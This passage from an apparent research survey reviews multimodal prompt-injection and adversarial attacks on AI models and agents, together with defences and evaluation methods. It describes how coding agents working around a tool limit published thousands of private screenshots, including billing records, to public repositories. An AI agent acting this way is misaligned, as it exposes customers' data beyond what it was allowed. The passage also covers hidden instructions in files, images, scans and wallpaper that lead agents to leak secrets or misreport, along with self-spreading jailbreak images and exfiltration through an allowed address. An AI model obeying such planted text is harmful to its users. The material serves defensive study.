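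Claude Sonnet leaked the secrets inside the coding tools Cursor and Antigravity but refused inside Claude Code, as did every other model the team tried there. The team concluded that the harness, the software that wraps the model and controls which files it loads, mattered more than the model. Malwarebytes gives no success rates, so it is hard to tell how reliable the leaks or refusals were.

*Beyond the Payload* (2026) also found that an attack's success depends on the harness. It hid instructions in a project's files and gave coding agents ordinary tasks. When the task was to run the project's tests, the attack succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time against GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex but only 11.8 per cent against the same model in another tool, OpenCode. When the task was to prepare the software environment, the rates were 31.0 and 17.1 per cent. For that second task, the rate in Codex ranged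 from 17.5 to 37.5 per cent depending on how the user phrased the request. The attacker controls neither the harness nor the user's wording. A success rate for GPT-5.4 therefore means little unless the paper also names the product and the task.

### A seller's photograph against a shopping agent

*Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2024) compares attacks that use words with attacks that use perturbations by running both against the same agent on simulated classified-advertisement, shopping and forum sites. The agent works for an honest user and reads pages through screenshots. The attacker is another user, such as a seller, who can change only their own listing. In some of the 200 tasks, the attacker tries to mislead the agent about a detail of an item, such as its price or colour. In others, the attacker tries to make the agent do something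 the user didn't ask for, such as put the item in the basket or leave a comment.

The attacker could add text to the listing or alter one photograph by an amount too small to notice. The photograph took up less than 5 per cent of the screenshot. The results below are for agents built on GPT-4o.

| What the seller changed | How the agent received the photograph | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
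| Text of the listing | In the screenshot | 40 |
| Photograph | With a caption from a public model that the attacker could inspect | 31 |
| Photograph | With a caption that GPT-4o wrote | 19 |
| Photograph | In the screenshot, with no caption | 10 |

The row with the public captioner is an example of relaxed capability. The attacker knows nothing about GPT-4o's internals, but having one small component triples the success rate. The attacker's text appeared in 92 per cent of the captions, but GPT-4o still failed to carry out the attacker's goal about two-thirds of the time. An older model, GPT-4V, carried out the attacker's goal in up to 67 per cent of tasks. Wu and colleagues guess that GPT-4o improved because it was trained to give less weight to untrusted text.

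Without that component, a computed perturbation worked a quarter as often as a sentence in the listing, which takes no technical skill to write. Wu and colleagues argue that altered photographs still deserve more attention because they are harder to notice and easier to deny. A seller could blame slightly odd pixels on the camera, but would have more trouble explaining hidden instructions in a listing.

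The experiment leaves out readable words inside the photograph because they would exceed its limit on pixel changes. Models often follow readable instructions in a picture, at least for trivial goals. *Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026) reports success rates of 73 to 100 per cent at making a model repeat a chosen word. Getting an agent to spend someone's money is harder, so these figures can't be compared directly with Wu and colleagues'.

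All these rates also apply only once the agent has opened the page with the trap. On a real shopping site, the agent might never reach the attacker's listing. The tests also used only tasks that an agent could complete without interference. The rates are therefore closer to the chance of harm per exposed agent than to an ordinary shopper's risk.

Adding a second model to check the agent's work helped only when the attack didn't reach the checker. An uncorrupted checker that could send work back for another try lowered the success rate of the attack through the captioner from 31 to 25 per cent. When the checker also received the attacker's caption, the rate rose to 36 per cent, because the checker accepted more of the attacker's actions and its feedback sometimes directed the agent to pursue the attacker's goal. An agent that compared several possible actions before choosing one showed the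 same pattern. The attack succeeded 26 per cent of the time when the part that scored the actions was clean and 38 per cent when it wasn't.

Attacks succeed more often when the altered picture fills more of the screenshot. In a separate test where the page also described the original picture in words, perturbations succeeded 13 per cent of the time when the picture measured 128 pixels and the screenshot 2,048, and 38 per cent of the time when they measured 256 and 512. Phones, with their smaller screens, may therefore be riskier than desktop computers. By this reasoning, a desktop background is riskier still, because it can fill the screen and appears in many screenshots. Scientific American describes an experiment in which altered wallpaper carried commands to an agent tidying a user's files.

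### Scans and surgical video

Attacks on AI models that read medical images have so far occurred only in experiments. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) asked four commercial models to describe images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, three each from CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, skin photography and microscope slides. For the 594 attacks, they added an instruction to say that the organ looked healthy, either in the typed prompt, in the image, or in another image shown just before.

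| Model | Cancers missed without an attack (%) | Cancers missed under attack (%) | Reported attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35 | 70 | 33 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17 | 57 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 89 | 67 |
| Reka Core | 41 | 92 | 51 |

The reported success rate is roughly the increase in missed cancers under attack. This is a fairer measure than the total, which would include the errors the models made without an attack, 41 per cent in Reka Core's case. Those error rates also suggest that none of these models was fit to read scans alone.

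Faint text did about as much harm as bold text to GPT-4o and Reka Core. Claude 3 Opus missed 69 per cent of the cancers when the text was bold and 14 per cent when it was faint, possibly because it couldn't read the faint text. But 14 per cent is well below the model's error rate with no attack, and results from only 18 images can be unstable.

To add the hidden instruction, an attacker needs access to the scan before the model processes it. Clusmann and colleagues suggest this access could come through an outside clinic that supplies scans on a disc, or through a malicious browser extension on a doctor's computer. Someone with that access could also replace the scan with a healthy person's, which would mislead the doctor as well as the model. But a doctor who looks at a scan with faint writing on it can still see the tumour, so the hidden instruction is most dangerous where a hospital uses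 the model to choose which scans a doctor looks at.

Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, then tested attacks on video, using 100 short clips and eight tasks, such as spotting bleeding, polyps or a needle left behind. The attacker typed misleading text into the prompt or overlaid it on the video. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

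| Model | No attack | Misleading text in the prompt | Misleading text throughout the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80 | 45 | 50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74 | 26 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 70 | 21 | 16 |
| o4-mini-high | 65 | 21 | 24 |

For each model, the two forms of attack ended within about five points of each other. Eric attempted the same comparison in a small test. The result supports the view that images are a new channel for an old problem. Clusmann and colleagues likewise found that typed and visible instructions were both harmful in nearly every case, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet the exception.

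The overlay's wording gives that view less support. In a closer look at bleeding, the false text read "No bleeding detected". Ignoring strangers' instructions would not help here, because the text makes a claim and contains no instruction. On ten clips with visible bleeding, it reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 100 to 77 per cent and Qwen2.5-VL's from 100 to 42 per cent. On ten clips without bleeding, text claiming that there was bleeding reduced Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy from 70 to 3 per cent.

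Zhang, Qadir and colleagues also asked the models to assess the blood's colour, flow, source and quantity before giving a verdict. The false text caused errors in these steps too, so the researchers conclude that the attack disrupts perception and doesn't just override the final answer. This conclusion seems premature, because a model that relies on the overlay's false claim might generate intermediate steps to match it, regardless of how it processed the image.

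### Voice, robots and vehicles

Much less research covers sound. Of the 65 studies that Jain and colleagues tabulate, 58 involve images or video and 9 involve audio. Sadasivan et al. played sounds through the air and showed that an attacker may need only to be within earshot of someone else's assistant. The harm depends on what the assistant is allowed to do. Background noise that makes a kitchen assistant mishear a recipe is a nuisance, but a voice that can order a bank transfer is much more serious.

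None of the attempts or demonstrations described here involved a robot or a vehicle. Their threat model would differ from the shopping agent's. Wu and colleagues could divide a web page into a trusted part, which the site's owner controls, and an untrusted part, which other users write. A street can't be divided this way because anyone can hold up a sign, without an account and often without leaving a record. A robot also can't ignore all writing, since it may have to obey a notice that closes a corridor.

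Readable text should have an even larger advantage over computed perturbations here, though this is an inference from the screen experiments. People design signs to be readable from a distance, in glare and at odd angles. A perturbation has to work under all of these conditions, and it usually fills only a small part of the camera's view. Someone who only wants a crash has easier methods, as with Gilmer and colleagues' stop sign. A forged instruction would matter more to an attacker who wants something specific, such as sending a delivery robot to the wrong door.

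### When many systems fail together

In the clearest incident in this area, AI coding agents exposed private images without any attacker being involved. Glow's *PixelLeak* reported in September 2026 that the agents had made public more than 13,000 internal images on GitHub, from developers at more than 300 organisations. Heaton (2026) explains in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself* that developers often ask an agent to show what a change looks like before and after, but GitHub's command-line program couldn't attach pictures to a proposed change. The agents instead created a new public repository, uploaded the screenshots and linked to them. Some of the screenshots showed customers' billing records.

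Hundreds of companies made the same mistake because their agents ran into the same gap in one tool and worked around it in the same way. Their safeguards also failed in the same way. Scanners that detect passwords in text don't scan screenshots, and 93 per cent of the cases were in repositories under employees' personal usernames, which Heaton points out are never covered by company-wide checks.

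A shared component leaves the average number of failures unchanged but makes mass failure much more likely. Suppose 1,000 companies use invoice readers, and each reader has a 1 per cent chance of failing when a certain kind of altered invoice circulates. If the failures are independent, about ten companies lose money, and the chance that more than 30 do is below one in ten million. If all the readers use the same encoder and either all fail or all work, the average is still ten, but there is a 1 per cent chance that all 1,000 fail.

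Agents that exchange images could make this worse, because one infected agent could infect others. Wu and colleagues mention a simulation of this in *Agent Smith*, a 2024 paper by Xiangming Gu and colleagues. According to its subtitle, one image can jailbreak a million agents "exponentially fast". In the simulation, the attacker had full knowledge of the model, and the agents received the altered image when they fetched pictures from a stored collection.

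A simple model, not taken from that paper, shows which assumptions matter. Let agents meet in random pairs, and let $p_t$ be the share of susceptible agents that hold the harmful image after $t$ rounds. Then

$$p_{t+1} = p_t + s\beta\,p_t(1-p_t) - \gamma\,p_t$$

Here $s$ is the share of all agents that run a model on which the image works, $\beta$ is the chance that a holder passes the image to a susceptible agent it meets that doesn't have it, and $\gamma$ is the chance that a holder loses the image in a given round, for example because newer pictures replace it. With $s = \beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0$, the share of agents without the image is squared in every round. Starting from one agent in a million, the image reaches about 65 per cent of agents after 20 rounds and more than 99.9 per cent after 23.

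The image spreads only if $s\beta > \gamma$. With $\beta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.2$, it settles at 60 per cent of agents if they all run the vulnerable model ($s = 1$), but dies out if only 30 per cent do ($s = 0.3$). Schaeffer and colleagues found that jailbreak images hardly ever work on a second model, so such an image should spread poorly among agents running different models. It would spread better where most agents run the same model, and better still if it only had to make them misread something, because such attacks transfer much more easily. A readable instruction might spread more easily than either, since any model that can read could pass it on.

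Large-scale harm might also come through a single user, if a model helped that person make a weapon. The earlier comparisons showed that several current models refuse harmful requests written in an image or spoken aloud about as reliably as typed ones. But those comparisons average over many kinds of request, and a good average could hide weaker refusals for the few kinds that matter most. An operator can transcribe speech and writing in pictures and run the filter for typed text on the result. This wouldn't catch a photograph of laboratory equipment with the question "What next?", because the danger isn't in the words. Protection against weapons requests also doesn't help much with the other attacks in this section. Clusmann and colleagues point out that techniques that block inherently harmful output don't defend against prompt injection, which can make a model give a false answer that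 looks harmless, such as "the liver looks healthy".

To cause large-scale harm through many agents, an image would have to work on the models that many of them use, reach those agents before anyone noticed, and be able to make them do something serious without a person's approval. There is separate evidence for each condition, but no attack recorded so far has met all three. Misleading images transfer between commercial models in experiments. The screenshot leak went unnoticed at hundreds of organisations. The calendar theft that Trail of Bits demonstrated needed a default setting that approved everything.

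## Defending without knowing which input is attacked

Li and colleagues want defences that work against any attack through any modality, keep the modalities working together and act inside the model. Their survey's table lists 32 defences and marks just six as doing all three. The marks describe how a defence is built, so a defence with all three can still fail.

### One corrupted input out of three

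A model with several inputs should cope better when one fails. If a car's camera fails, its laser scanner can still detect the lorry ahead. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) tests whether this holds when an attacker chooses the fault. The models, which weren't chat assistants, each took three inputs, passed each one through its own feature extractor (the equivalent of an encoder) and combined the results in a fusion network. The attacker alters one input, up to a set limit, and the defender doesn't know which one. In the main tests, the attacker knows the whole model, including any defence.

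The models had to name the action in a kitchen video, find cars and other road users, or tell whether a film reviewer's comments were positive. Without an attack, ordinary models named the action correctly in 30.2 per cent of clips, scored 93.5 out of 100 for finding cars, and judged 79.8 per cent of the reviews correctly. The table gives the same measures under attack.

| Task | Attacked input | Ordinary model | Model with robust fusion | Model that never used that input |
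|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions | Video frames | 0.0 | 16.8 | 21.9 |
| | Motion | 0.0 | 22.1 | 23.8 |
| | Sound | 0.0 | 22.1 | 25.6 |
| Finding cars | Camera picture | 14.3 | 85.1 | 90.4 |
| | Depth from laser | 1.6 | 87.8 | 93.2 |
| | Depth from stereo cameras | 3.6 | 89.8 | 92.8 |
| Film reviews | Sound | 56.9 | 73.2 | 78.6 |
| | Video | 51.2 | 69.9 | 73.4 |
| | Text | 39.5 | 66.1 | 69.8 |

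Changing one word per sentence made the ordinary model less accurate than a coin toss at judging reviews, even though its other two inputs were intact. A second ordinary model, which averaged the scores of three single-input models, did about as badly. This may be because one large wrong score can outweigh two smaller correct ones. For example, if two inputs each favour the right answer by 3 points and the altered one favours a wrong answer by 20, the average favours the wrong answer by $(20-3-3)/3 \approx 4.7$.

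The attacker didn't need to know how the model combined its inputs. In a further test on the kitchen videos, Yang and colleagues trained a separate classifier on top of one input's extractor and used it to build the alteration, without using the fusion network or the other two inputs. The ordinary models then named the right action in at most 0.5 per cent of clips. This strongly supports the 2025 version of relaxed capability, in which knowledge of one modality can be enough. But the attacker apparently had an exact copy of the extractor, and any wrong answer counted as a success. Zini and colleagues' attack on newer models also nearly always worked under those conditions.

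### Finding the input that disagrees

The remedy adds a small network that compares the three sets of vectors and estimates which input, if any, doesn't fit with the others. Its four outputs, $o_1$ to $o_4$, are the probabilities that the attacker altered the first, second or third input, or none of them. The model also has four ways of combining the vectors. Three of them, $e_1$ to $e_3$, each leave out one input, and $e_4$ uses everything. The result is a weighted sum:

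$$z_{\text{out}} = o_1e_1 + o_2e_2 + o_3e_3 + o_4e_4$$

If the network assigns a very high probability to the sound having been altered, nearly all the weight goes to the combination without sound. Yang and colleagues trained the network and the fusion stage on attacks against the defended model and did not change the extractors. The defence did little harm to accuracy on unaltered inputs. The score for finding cars fell from 93.5 to 90.6, while accuracy on the other two tasks rose slightly.

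Checking whether the inputs agree helps most when they carry the same information. On the road scenes, where all three inputs show the positions of the same objects, the network identified the altered input at least 93 per cent of the time. On the kitchen videos it did so 73 to 89 per cent of the time, and it wrongly flagged an input in a third of the unaltered clips. The sound of chopping fits a carrot as well as an onion, so sound and picture can carry different information without contradicting each other.

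Some of the protection on the film reviews must come from training the fusion stage on attacks, rather than from spotting the altered input. When the researchers replaced the network's predictions of which input was altered with random ones, accuracy on the film reviews under an attack on sound was 74.5 per cent, slightly better than the trained network's 73.2. Random predictions did worse than the trained network when the attack was on video or text, and on the kitchen videos they reduced accuracy under attack to zero.

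One comparison supports requiring access to internal stages. The version of the network that compared internal vectors identified altered motion in 89 per cent of kitchen clips, while a version that compared only the answers each input produced alone did so in 41 per cent. A company that rents its model through an interface could build only the weaker version.

With two inputs, disagreement shows that something is wrong but not which input to distrust. With three, an attacker who controls two can make them agree on a falsehood, so that the unaltered input looks like the corrupted one. Yang and colleagues leave attacks on several inputs to future work, but one of their tasks may be vulnerable to them. The picture and the stereo depth map both come from cameras, so a misleading pattern painted on a lorry could distort both, and the model might then discard the laser data. Their experiment couldn't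 show this because it altered each input separately. The number of sources an attacker can't reach is therefore a better guide to safety than the number of modalities. For example, an invoice and a covering email from the same supplier count as one source, and the customer's own purchase order counts as a second.

### Hardened encoders

Developers harden an encoder by training it on images altered to mislead it. They assume that the attacker alters images and keeps each change small. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) built versions of LLaVA around different encoders and attacked each version with full knowledge of the model. The table gives accuracy on questions about text in pictures, the task closest to reading an invoice.

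| Image encoder | No attack | Changes up to 4/255 | Strongest attack, up to 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 42.9 | 6.2 | 0 |
| FARE, hardened but kept close to CLIP | 31.0 | 15.5 | 5.7 |
| Hardened from the start on web images and captions, same size as CLIP | 39.0 | 29.5 | 16.4 |
| The same method with a larger encoder | 42.3 | 32.1 | 17.8 |

FARE's vectors stay close to the originals so that a developer can swap the encoder into a finished model, but this lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by 12 points. The better encoders required a model trained around them. With such a model, an encoder of equal size lost about four points and the larger encoder lost almost none, though some of that recovery is probably due to size. The strongest attack still removed more than half of the best version's accuracy.

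The order of training also matters. When Malik and colleagues trained a model with the ordinary encoder on altered images, its average accuracy on four sets of questions fell from 54.5 to 36.5 per cent without an attack and was zero under the strongest attack. The same training helped a model whose encoder had already been hardened. Its accuracy under attack rose from 25.9 to 30.2 per cent, though its accuracy on unaltered images fell by 2.5 points. The rest of the model apparently can't learn to compensate for an encoder that passes on badly distorted vectors.

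Adding random noise to each picture before it reaches the encoder takes much less compute than hardening the model. The noise raised the ordinary model's performance under attack from near zero to about the level of the hardened models, with little loss on unaltered pictures. It still worked against an attacker who expected noise, but not against one who had full access and adapted to the complete defence.

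Jain and colleagues point out that hardening mainly helps against manipulated signals, not against a model that treats text in a picture as a command. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which training a model against attacks on one channel made it less robust to attacks on others. The proposed remedy was to train on attacks through several channels. The paper also covers MMCert, a defence that gives mathematical guarantees for multimodal models, but such guarantees apply only to changes within a stated bound.

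### Detectors that read internal states

A detector that reads the language model's internal vectors doesn't need to know how a harmful request arrived. Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *HiddenDetect*, one of the six defences with all three marks, start from a list of words typical of refusals, such as "sorry" and "illegal". At each layer, they convert the vector at the last input position into scores for every word in the vocabulary, $h_l$, and compare these with a vector $r$ that marks the refusal words:

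$$F_l = \frac{h_l \cdot r}{\|h_l\|\,\|r\|}$$

The method uses six safe and six unsafe prompts to find the layers where $F_l$ best separates the two. It classifies a prompt as unsafe if the prompt's combined score over those layers passes a threshold. The method needs access to the model's internals but no training. It also assumes that those internals partly distinguish harmful requests from safe ones, even when the model is about to comply.

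On LLaVA-1.6, the detector reached an average AUC of 0.922 over four sets of prompts, compared with 0.798 for the best of the seven other detectors in the main comparison. The detector averaged 0.903 on CogVLM and 0.826 on Qwen-VL. The results for images are hard to interpret because the unsafe examples came from collections of jailbreaks, many with a request written in the picture, while the safe ones came from a general test of visual skills. A detector could do well by recognising the format of the jailbreaks. For typed prompts, Jiang and colleagues partly controlled for this by writing harmless questions in the same style as the attacks, but they made no matching set of images.

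An AUC also doesn't show how many harmless users the system would turn away. On typed prompts that include harmless requests with alarming words, the detector's AUC on LLaVA was 0.868. If safe and unsafe scores follow bell curves of equal width, their means are $d' = \sqrt{2}\,z(0.868) \approx 1.58$ standard deviations apart. A threshold that caught 90 per cent of the unsafe prompts would then flag about 38 per cent of the safe ones. For the detector's best result, an AUC of 0.997 on one set of images, the same calculation gives about half a per cent.

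A detector's average score can also hide its failure on one attack. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) retested an adapted version of GradSafe, a detector that uses the model's gradients. Its average AUC on LLaVA was 0.73, but its AUC on one of the five attacks was 0.06, which means the detector nearly always rated that attack as safer than a harmless prompt. The paper's own detector scored at least 0.9997 on all five.

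HiddenDetect works for any modality, but only against requests that the model might refuse. An invoice altered to show a false total gives the model no reason to refuse, so HiddenDetect would not detect it. The survey's marks don't reflect this limit. The survey also credits textual unlearning only with acting inside the model, although text-only training protected models against requests in images.

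### Filters before and after the model

Filters are easier to install because they don't change the model. *SoK* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2024), a review that treats the security and safety of multimodal models as a continuum, tested 15 defences, most of them filters. In one experiment, a CLIP model matched pictures to captions with 77.9 per cent accuracy when it was not under attack. The defences in that experiment were reducing the number of colour levels, JPEG compression, and JPEG compression combined with LanguageTool, a grammar checker that cleaned the text.

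| What the attacker altered | No defence | Fewer colour levels | JPEG | JPEG and LanguageTool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 61.8 | 48.9 | 61.5 | 62.9 |
| Picture | 28.8 | 66.3 | 78.3 | 78.6 |
| Both, separately | 17.0 | 47.0 | 58.3 | 60.3 |
| Both, in coordination | 6.6 | 45.5 | 50.0 | 51.8 |

The figures partly support the warning that defending each modality separately can disturb the relations between them. When the attacker had altered only the text, reducing the colours of the unaltered picture lowered accuracy by another 13 points. JPEG compression caused almost no such harm, so the choice of filter matters more than whether it handles one modality at a time. Cleaning both inputs also meant the defender did not need to know which one was corrupt, though accuracy under the coordinated attack was still a third below normal.

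These filters depend on the attacker not having prepared for them, and Zhang and colleagues largely overcame JPEG compression by accounting for it in their attack. Filters that check each input separately also miss pairs of inputs that are harmful only in combination.

A filter on the model's output avoids some of these problems because it examines the answer, whatever caused it. Sun and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to check MiniGPT-4's answers to 40 harmful requests, each accompanied by an altered image. The attack success rate fell from 47.5–85 per cent to 2.5–5 per cent. With JPEG compression alone, it was 22.5–35 per cent.

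They didn't report how many good answers the output filter blocked. It was instructed to flag legal opinions, financial advice and health consultation as well as violence and fraud, so it might block much of the useful work in a hospital or an accounts office. It also wouldn't catch a false total, which looks like any other number. A check of this kind typically takes one to three seconds, compared with less than a hundredth of a second for JPEG compression.

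### What the defence index measures

From these and similar tests, Sun and colleagues conclude that safeguards at system level protect more consistently than defences at model level. They summarise each defence with a Defence Coverage Index, which is the share of the tested attacks on which it passes:

$$\text{DCI} = \frac{\text{number of attacks on which the defence passes}}{\text{number of attacks tested}}$$

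The pass mark differs between experiments. To pass, a defence had to keep accuracy above 50 per cent for matching captions, and attack success below 5 per cent for altered jailbreak images and below 20 per cent for requests written in pictures. Each index also covers only three to five conditions, so 0.5 in one experiment isn't comparable with 0.5 in another. Small differences can also decide an index. The output filter got 0.50 on the jailbreak images because attack success was exactly 5 per cent in two of the four conditions. With 40 requests, one fewer harmful answer in each of those two would have raised its index to 1.00.

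At least one printed score doesn't follow from the stated rule. Five text-only prompt injection attacks tested whether a defence could spot added instructions. To pass, it had to lower attack success and reach an F1 above 0.85. One defence, which checks whether the model can still return an answer known in advance, had no false alarms, so its F1 depends only on its detection rate $D$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2D}{1+D}$$

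The defence's detection rates were 4, 77, 13, 13 and 63 per cent. Only the 77 per cent rate gives an F1 above 0.85, so the index should be 0.20, not the published 0.80. The published figure fits if one ignores F1 and counts the attacks whose success rate fell.

The detectors in this test differed widely in how often they raised false alarms. A language model asked to judge each message flagged 69 per cent of harmless ones, and a version that counted the tasks in a message flagged 33 per cent. DataSentinel, a detector trained for the purpose, caught every attack with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. That result comes from text messages in a spam-detection task, so it is weak evidence of how well DataSentinel would catch instructions in pictures.

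The broader conclusion also depends on what counts as a system-level safeguard. The ones tested were output filters and detectors of injected text. The model-level defences were mostly filters on inputs or training data, and none retrained the model under attack. The experiments therefore compare checks in different places rather than limits on a system with changes to a model. Even in that comparison, JPEG compression did as well as the output filter against one family of image attacks, with both reducing the success rate to zero.

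Sun and colleagues add a theoretical argument, borrowing a formula for the capacity of a noisy communication channel:

$$C = B\log_2(1+\gamma)$$

They read $C$ as the capacity for harm, $B$ as the range of actions open to the attacker and $\gamma$ as the strength of the attack relative to noise. If $\gamma = 1{,}023$, then $C = 10B$. Halving $\gamma$ reduces $C$ only to about $9B$, while halving $B$ halves $C$. The calculation is right, but nobody has shown that harm from an AI system follows this formula, and the conclusion that limiting the attacker's actions helps more than weakening the attack follows from the choice of formula. A filter that blocks 99 per cent of attacks doesn't obviously act like a modest cut in $\gamma$.

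### Limits on what the system may do

The case for limiting permissions doesn't depend on the formula. Sun and colleagues propose dividing a system into parts with few privileges, so that a corrupted image reader can't send emails, and shutting the system down if harmful outputs become too frequent. They didn't test either idea. A shutdown rule could also let attackers stop the service by provoking harmful outputs. Evidence from products is more encouraging for limiting permissions, since the calendar theft Trail of Bits demonstrated depended on automatic approval.

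A company might let its invoice reader prepare payments only to bank accounts already on file, and only up to the amount on the purchase order. To apply this rule, the company doesn't need to know which input is corrupt or what kind of attack it is, and it doesn't need access to the model's internals. The rule does depend on the supplier being unable to change the purchase order or the stored account. It also delays payments to honest suppliers who change banks or add a legitimate charge.

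A limit like this caps the loss but doesn't prevent the error. If the order was for £10,000 and the true bill is £8,000, a supplier who makes the assistant read £9,900 still gains £1,900.

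## What an evaluation of a multimodal system should test

A company that limits what its invoice reader can pay still needs to know how often an altered invoice would fool the system. It can't learn this from published success rates, because they come from other products, tasks and attackers. The company has to run its own tests, and it should choose them based on its threat model.

### From a threat model to a list of tests

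Suppose a system accepts text, images, audio and video. An attacker might control any one of these or any combination, which gives $2^4 - 1 = 15$ possible sets of attacked inputs. The attacker might be able only to send queries, might also have a copy of one component, or might have the whole model. The aim might be a wrong answer, forbidden output or an action that nobody authorised. Multiplying these gives

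$$15 \times 3 \times 3 = 135$$

cases to test.

Each case needs many trials. If an attack's true success rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance that all $n$ trials fail is $(1-p)^n$. With $p = 0.01$ and $n = 300$, that chance is just under 5 per cent, so a tester who sees no success in 300 trials can be about 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 per cent. Testing all 135 cases this way would take 40,500 trials. Showing with the same confidence that each rate is below 0.1 per cent would take about ten times as many.

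Many of the cases are redundant, though, because an attacker with extra access can choose not to use it. Let $r(S,k,h)$ be the success rate of the best possible attack by someone who controls the inputs in the set $S$, has knowledge $k$ and wants to cause harm $h$. Then

$$r(S,k,h) \le r(S',k',h)$$

whenever $S'$ contains $S$ and $k'$ includes $k$. A system that withstood an attacker with all four inputs and the whole model would withstand the weaker attackers too, so three tests, one for each harm, would cover all 135 cases. Few systems would pass those three, given how much accuracy even hardened encoders lose to an attacker with full knowledge. Testers need the intermediate cases to find out how much access an attacker must have before the protection fails.

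The inequality applies to the best possible attack, which testers may not find. A gradient-based search can fail where a plain sentence succeeds, so testers with full access to the model should still try simple methods such as this.

For the invoice reader, most of the 135 cases drop out.

| | Full list | Invoice reader |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked inputs | Any combination of four modalities | The photograph, the covering email, or both |
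| Knowledge | Queries only, one component, or the whole model | Queries only, or a copy of the public image encoder |
| Harm | Wrong answer, forbidden output or unauthorised action | A false total, or a payment or disclosure that nobody approved |
| Number of cases | 135 | 12 |

The assistant takes no sound or video, its language model is secret, and a supplier gains nothing by making it write forbidden text. The table counts sources of input instead of modalities because the user's question and the supplier's email are both text, but only the email is hostile. If the company also distrusts its staff, the typed question becomes a third hostile source and the number of input sets rises from three to seven.

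It makes sense to begin with the two hardest of the 12 cases, in which the supplier controls both the photograph and the email and has the encoder. If the assistant fails, testing each input separately will show which one carried the attack.

No version of this list covers a backdoor. For that danger the company has to check where the model's parts came from.

### What a claim of safety should state

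An evaluation should test a claim specific enough to check, rather than "the assistant resists prompt injection." One such claim would be that, in 300 trials, a supplier who controlled the photograph and the covering email, and had the public image encoder, never got the assistant to report a total chosen in advance.

The claim should also name the software around the model, since the same attack on GPT-5.4 succeeded more than four times as often in one coding tool as in another. It should report the assistant's accuracy on unaltered invoices too. Otherwise an assistant that rejected every invoice would pass, and ordinary misreadings would count as successful attacks.

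An evaluation should test a system's restrictions separately, including the routes they leave open. VentureBeat describes a test in which the security company PromptArmor placed a file with hidden instructions in a folder that the user had connected to Cowork, an Anthropic assistant that works on files. Claude then sent private data out through Anthropic's own web address, which the restrictions allowed. A test that tried only forbidden addresses would have missed this attack, which worked with both Claude Haiku and Claude Opus 4.5.

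### Tests whose text gives the answer away

A benchmark can contain pictures without testing whether a model uses them. *VLSBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports this fault in tests of harmful requests. If a picture shows gambling and the question asks about an online gambling site, a model can refuse without looking at the picture. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues found the opposite fault in some tests of combined inputs, where the picture gives away the answer.

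An automatic judge rated the image-text pairs in four older benchmarks, then rated each text without its picture. In every benchmark, fewer than 1 per cent of the pairs were rated harmful only when the picture was included. But a judge that made little use of the pictures would produce the same result. In one benchmark, the judge rated just 31 per cent of the pairs harmful, so it may have missed those where the danger was visual. Hu and colleagues repeated the check with GPT-4o as the judge.

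Training models and testing them on both kinds of benchmark gives better evidence. Hu and colleagues built their own benchmark, VLSBench, by rewriting harmful questions until the text looked harmless and the danger was only in the picture. The table gives the percentage of safe answers, counting warnings as safe.

| Model and added safety training | SafeBench (older) | VLSBench |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, none | 50.6 | 6.6 |
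| LLaVA-1.5-7B, text only | 96.4 | 14.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, best image-text method on VLSBench | 96.4 | 35.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, none | 87.2 | 13.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, text only | 98.8 | 67.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, images and text | 100 | 78.4 |

Text-only training appears to solve the problem for LLaVA on the older benchmark but barely helps on VLSBench. Hu and colleagues use this difference to explain Chakraborty and colleagues' finding that unlearning on text alone protected models against image attacks.

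The results for Qwen2-VL complicate that explanation. Text-only training raised its score on VLSBench by 54 points, more than four-fifths of the gain from training on images and text. What a model learns from text can apparently carry over to dangers that only a picture reveals, at least in a stronger model. Both kinds of training also lowered Qwen2-VL's score on MM-Vet, a general test of visual skills, from 53.8 to 46.5 with text alone and to 30.3 with images and text. Every pair in VLSBench is dangerous, so overcaution doesn't lower a model's score on it.

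Another of their results shows that a safety score may have little to do with recognising danger. On a sample of 200 pairs, Qwen2-VL gave safe answers 16.0 per cent of the time with the picture and 29.5 per cent without it, so the higher score can't have come from detecting a hazard in the picture.

Testers can easily run each item with both inputs, with the text alone, and with the picture alone. If one input alone produces nearly the same score as both together, the test doesn't measure how the model combines them.

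### When the judge is wrong

Researchers usually have another model decide whether an attack succeeded, because people can't read tens of thousands of answers. Suppose the true success rate is $r$, the judge recognises a share $s$ of the real successes, and it wrongly counts a share $f$ of the failures as successes. The measured rate is then

$$m = sr + f(1-r)$$

With a judge that has $s = 0.9$ and $f = 0.05$, attacks that succeed half the time have a measured success rate of 47.5 per cent, which is close enough for most purposes. If attacks succeed 1 per cent of the time, the measured rate is about 5.9 per cent, and most of the reported successes are the judge's mistakes. Judge errors therefore most undermine claims that attacks rarely work, which are the claims that matter for safety.

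If the tester knows $s$ and $f$, the formula gives the true rate as $r = (m-f)/(s-f)$. To find them, people must check some of the judge's decisions. When the measured rate is low, they can check every reported success and a random sample of the rest.

That assumes the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the attack. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Attacker Moves Second* that a search for successful attacks may instead find answers that fool the judge, since the judge is also a model. They checked all their successful attacks by hand.

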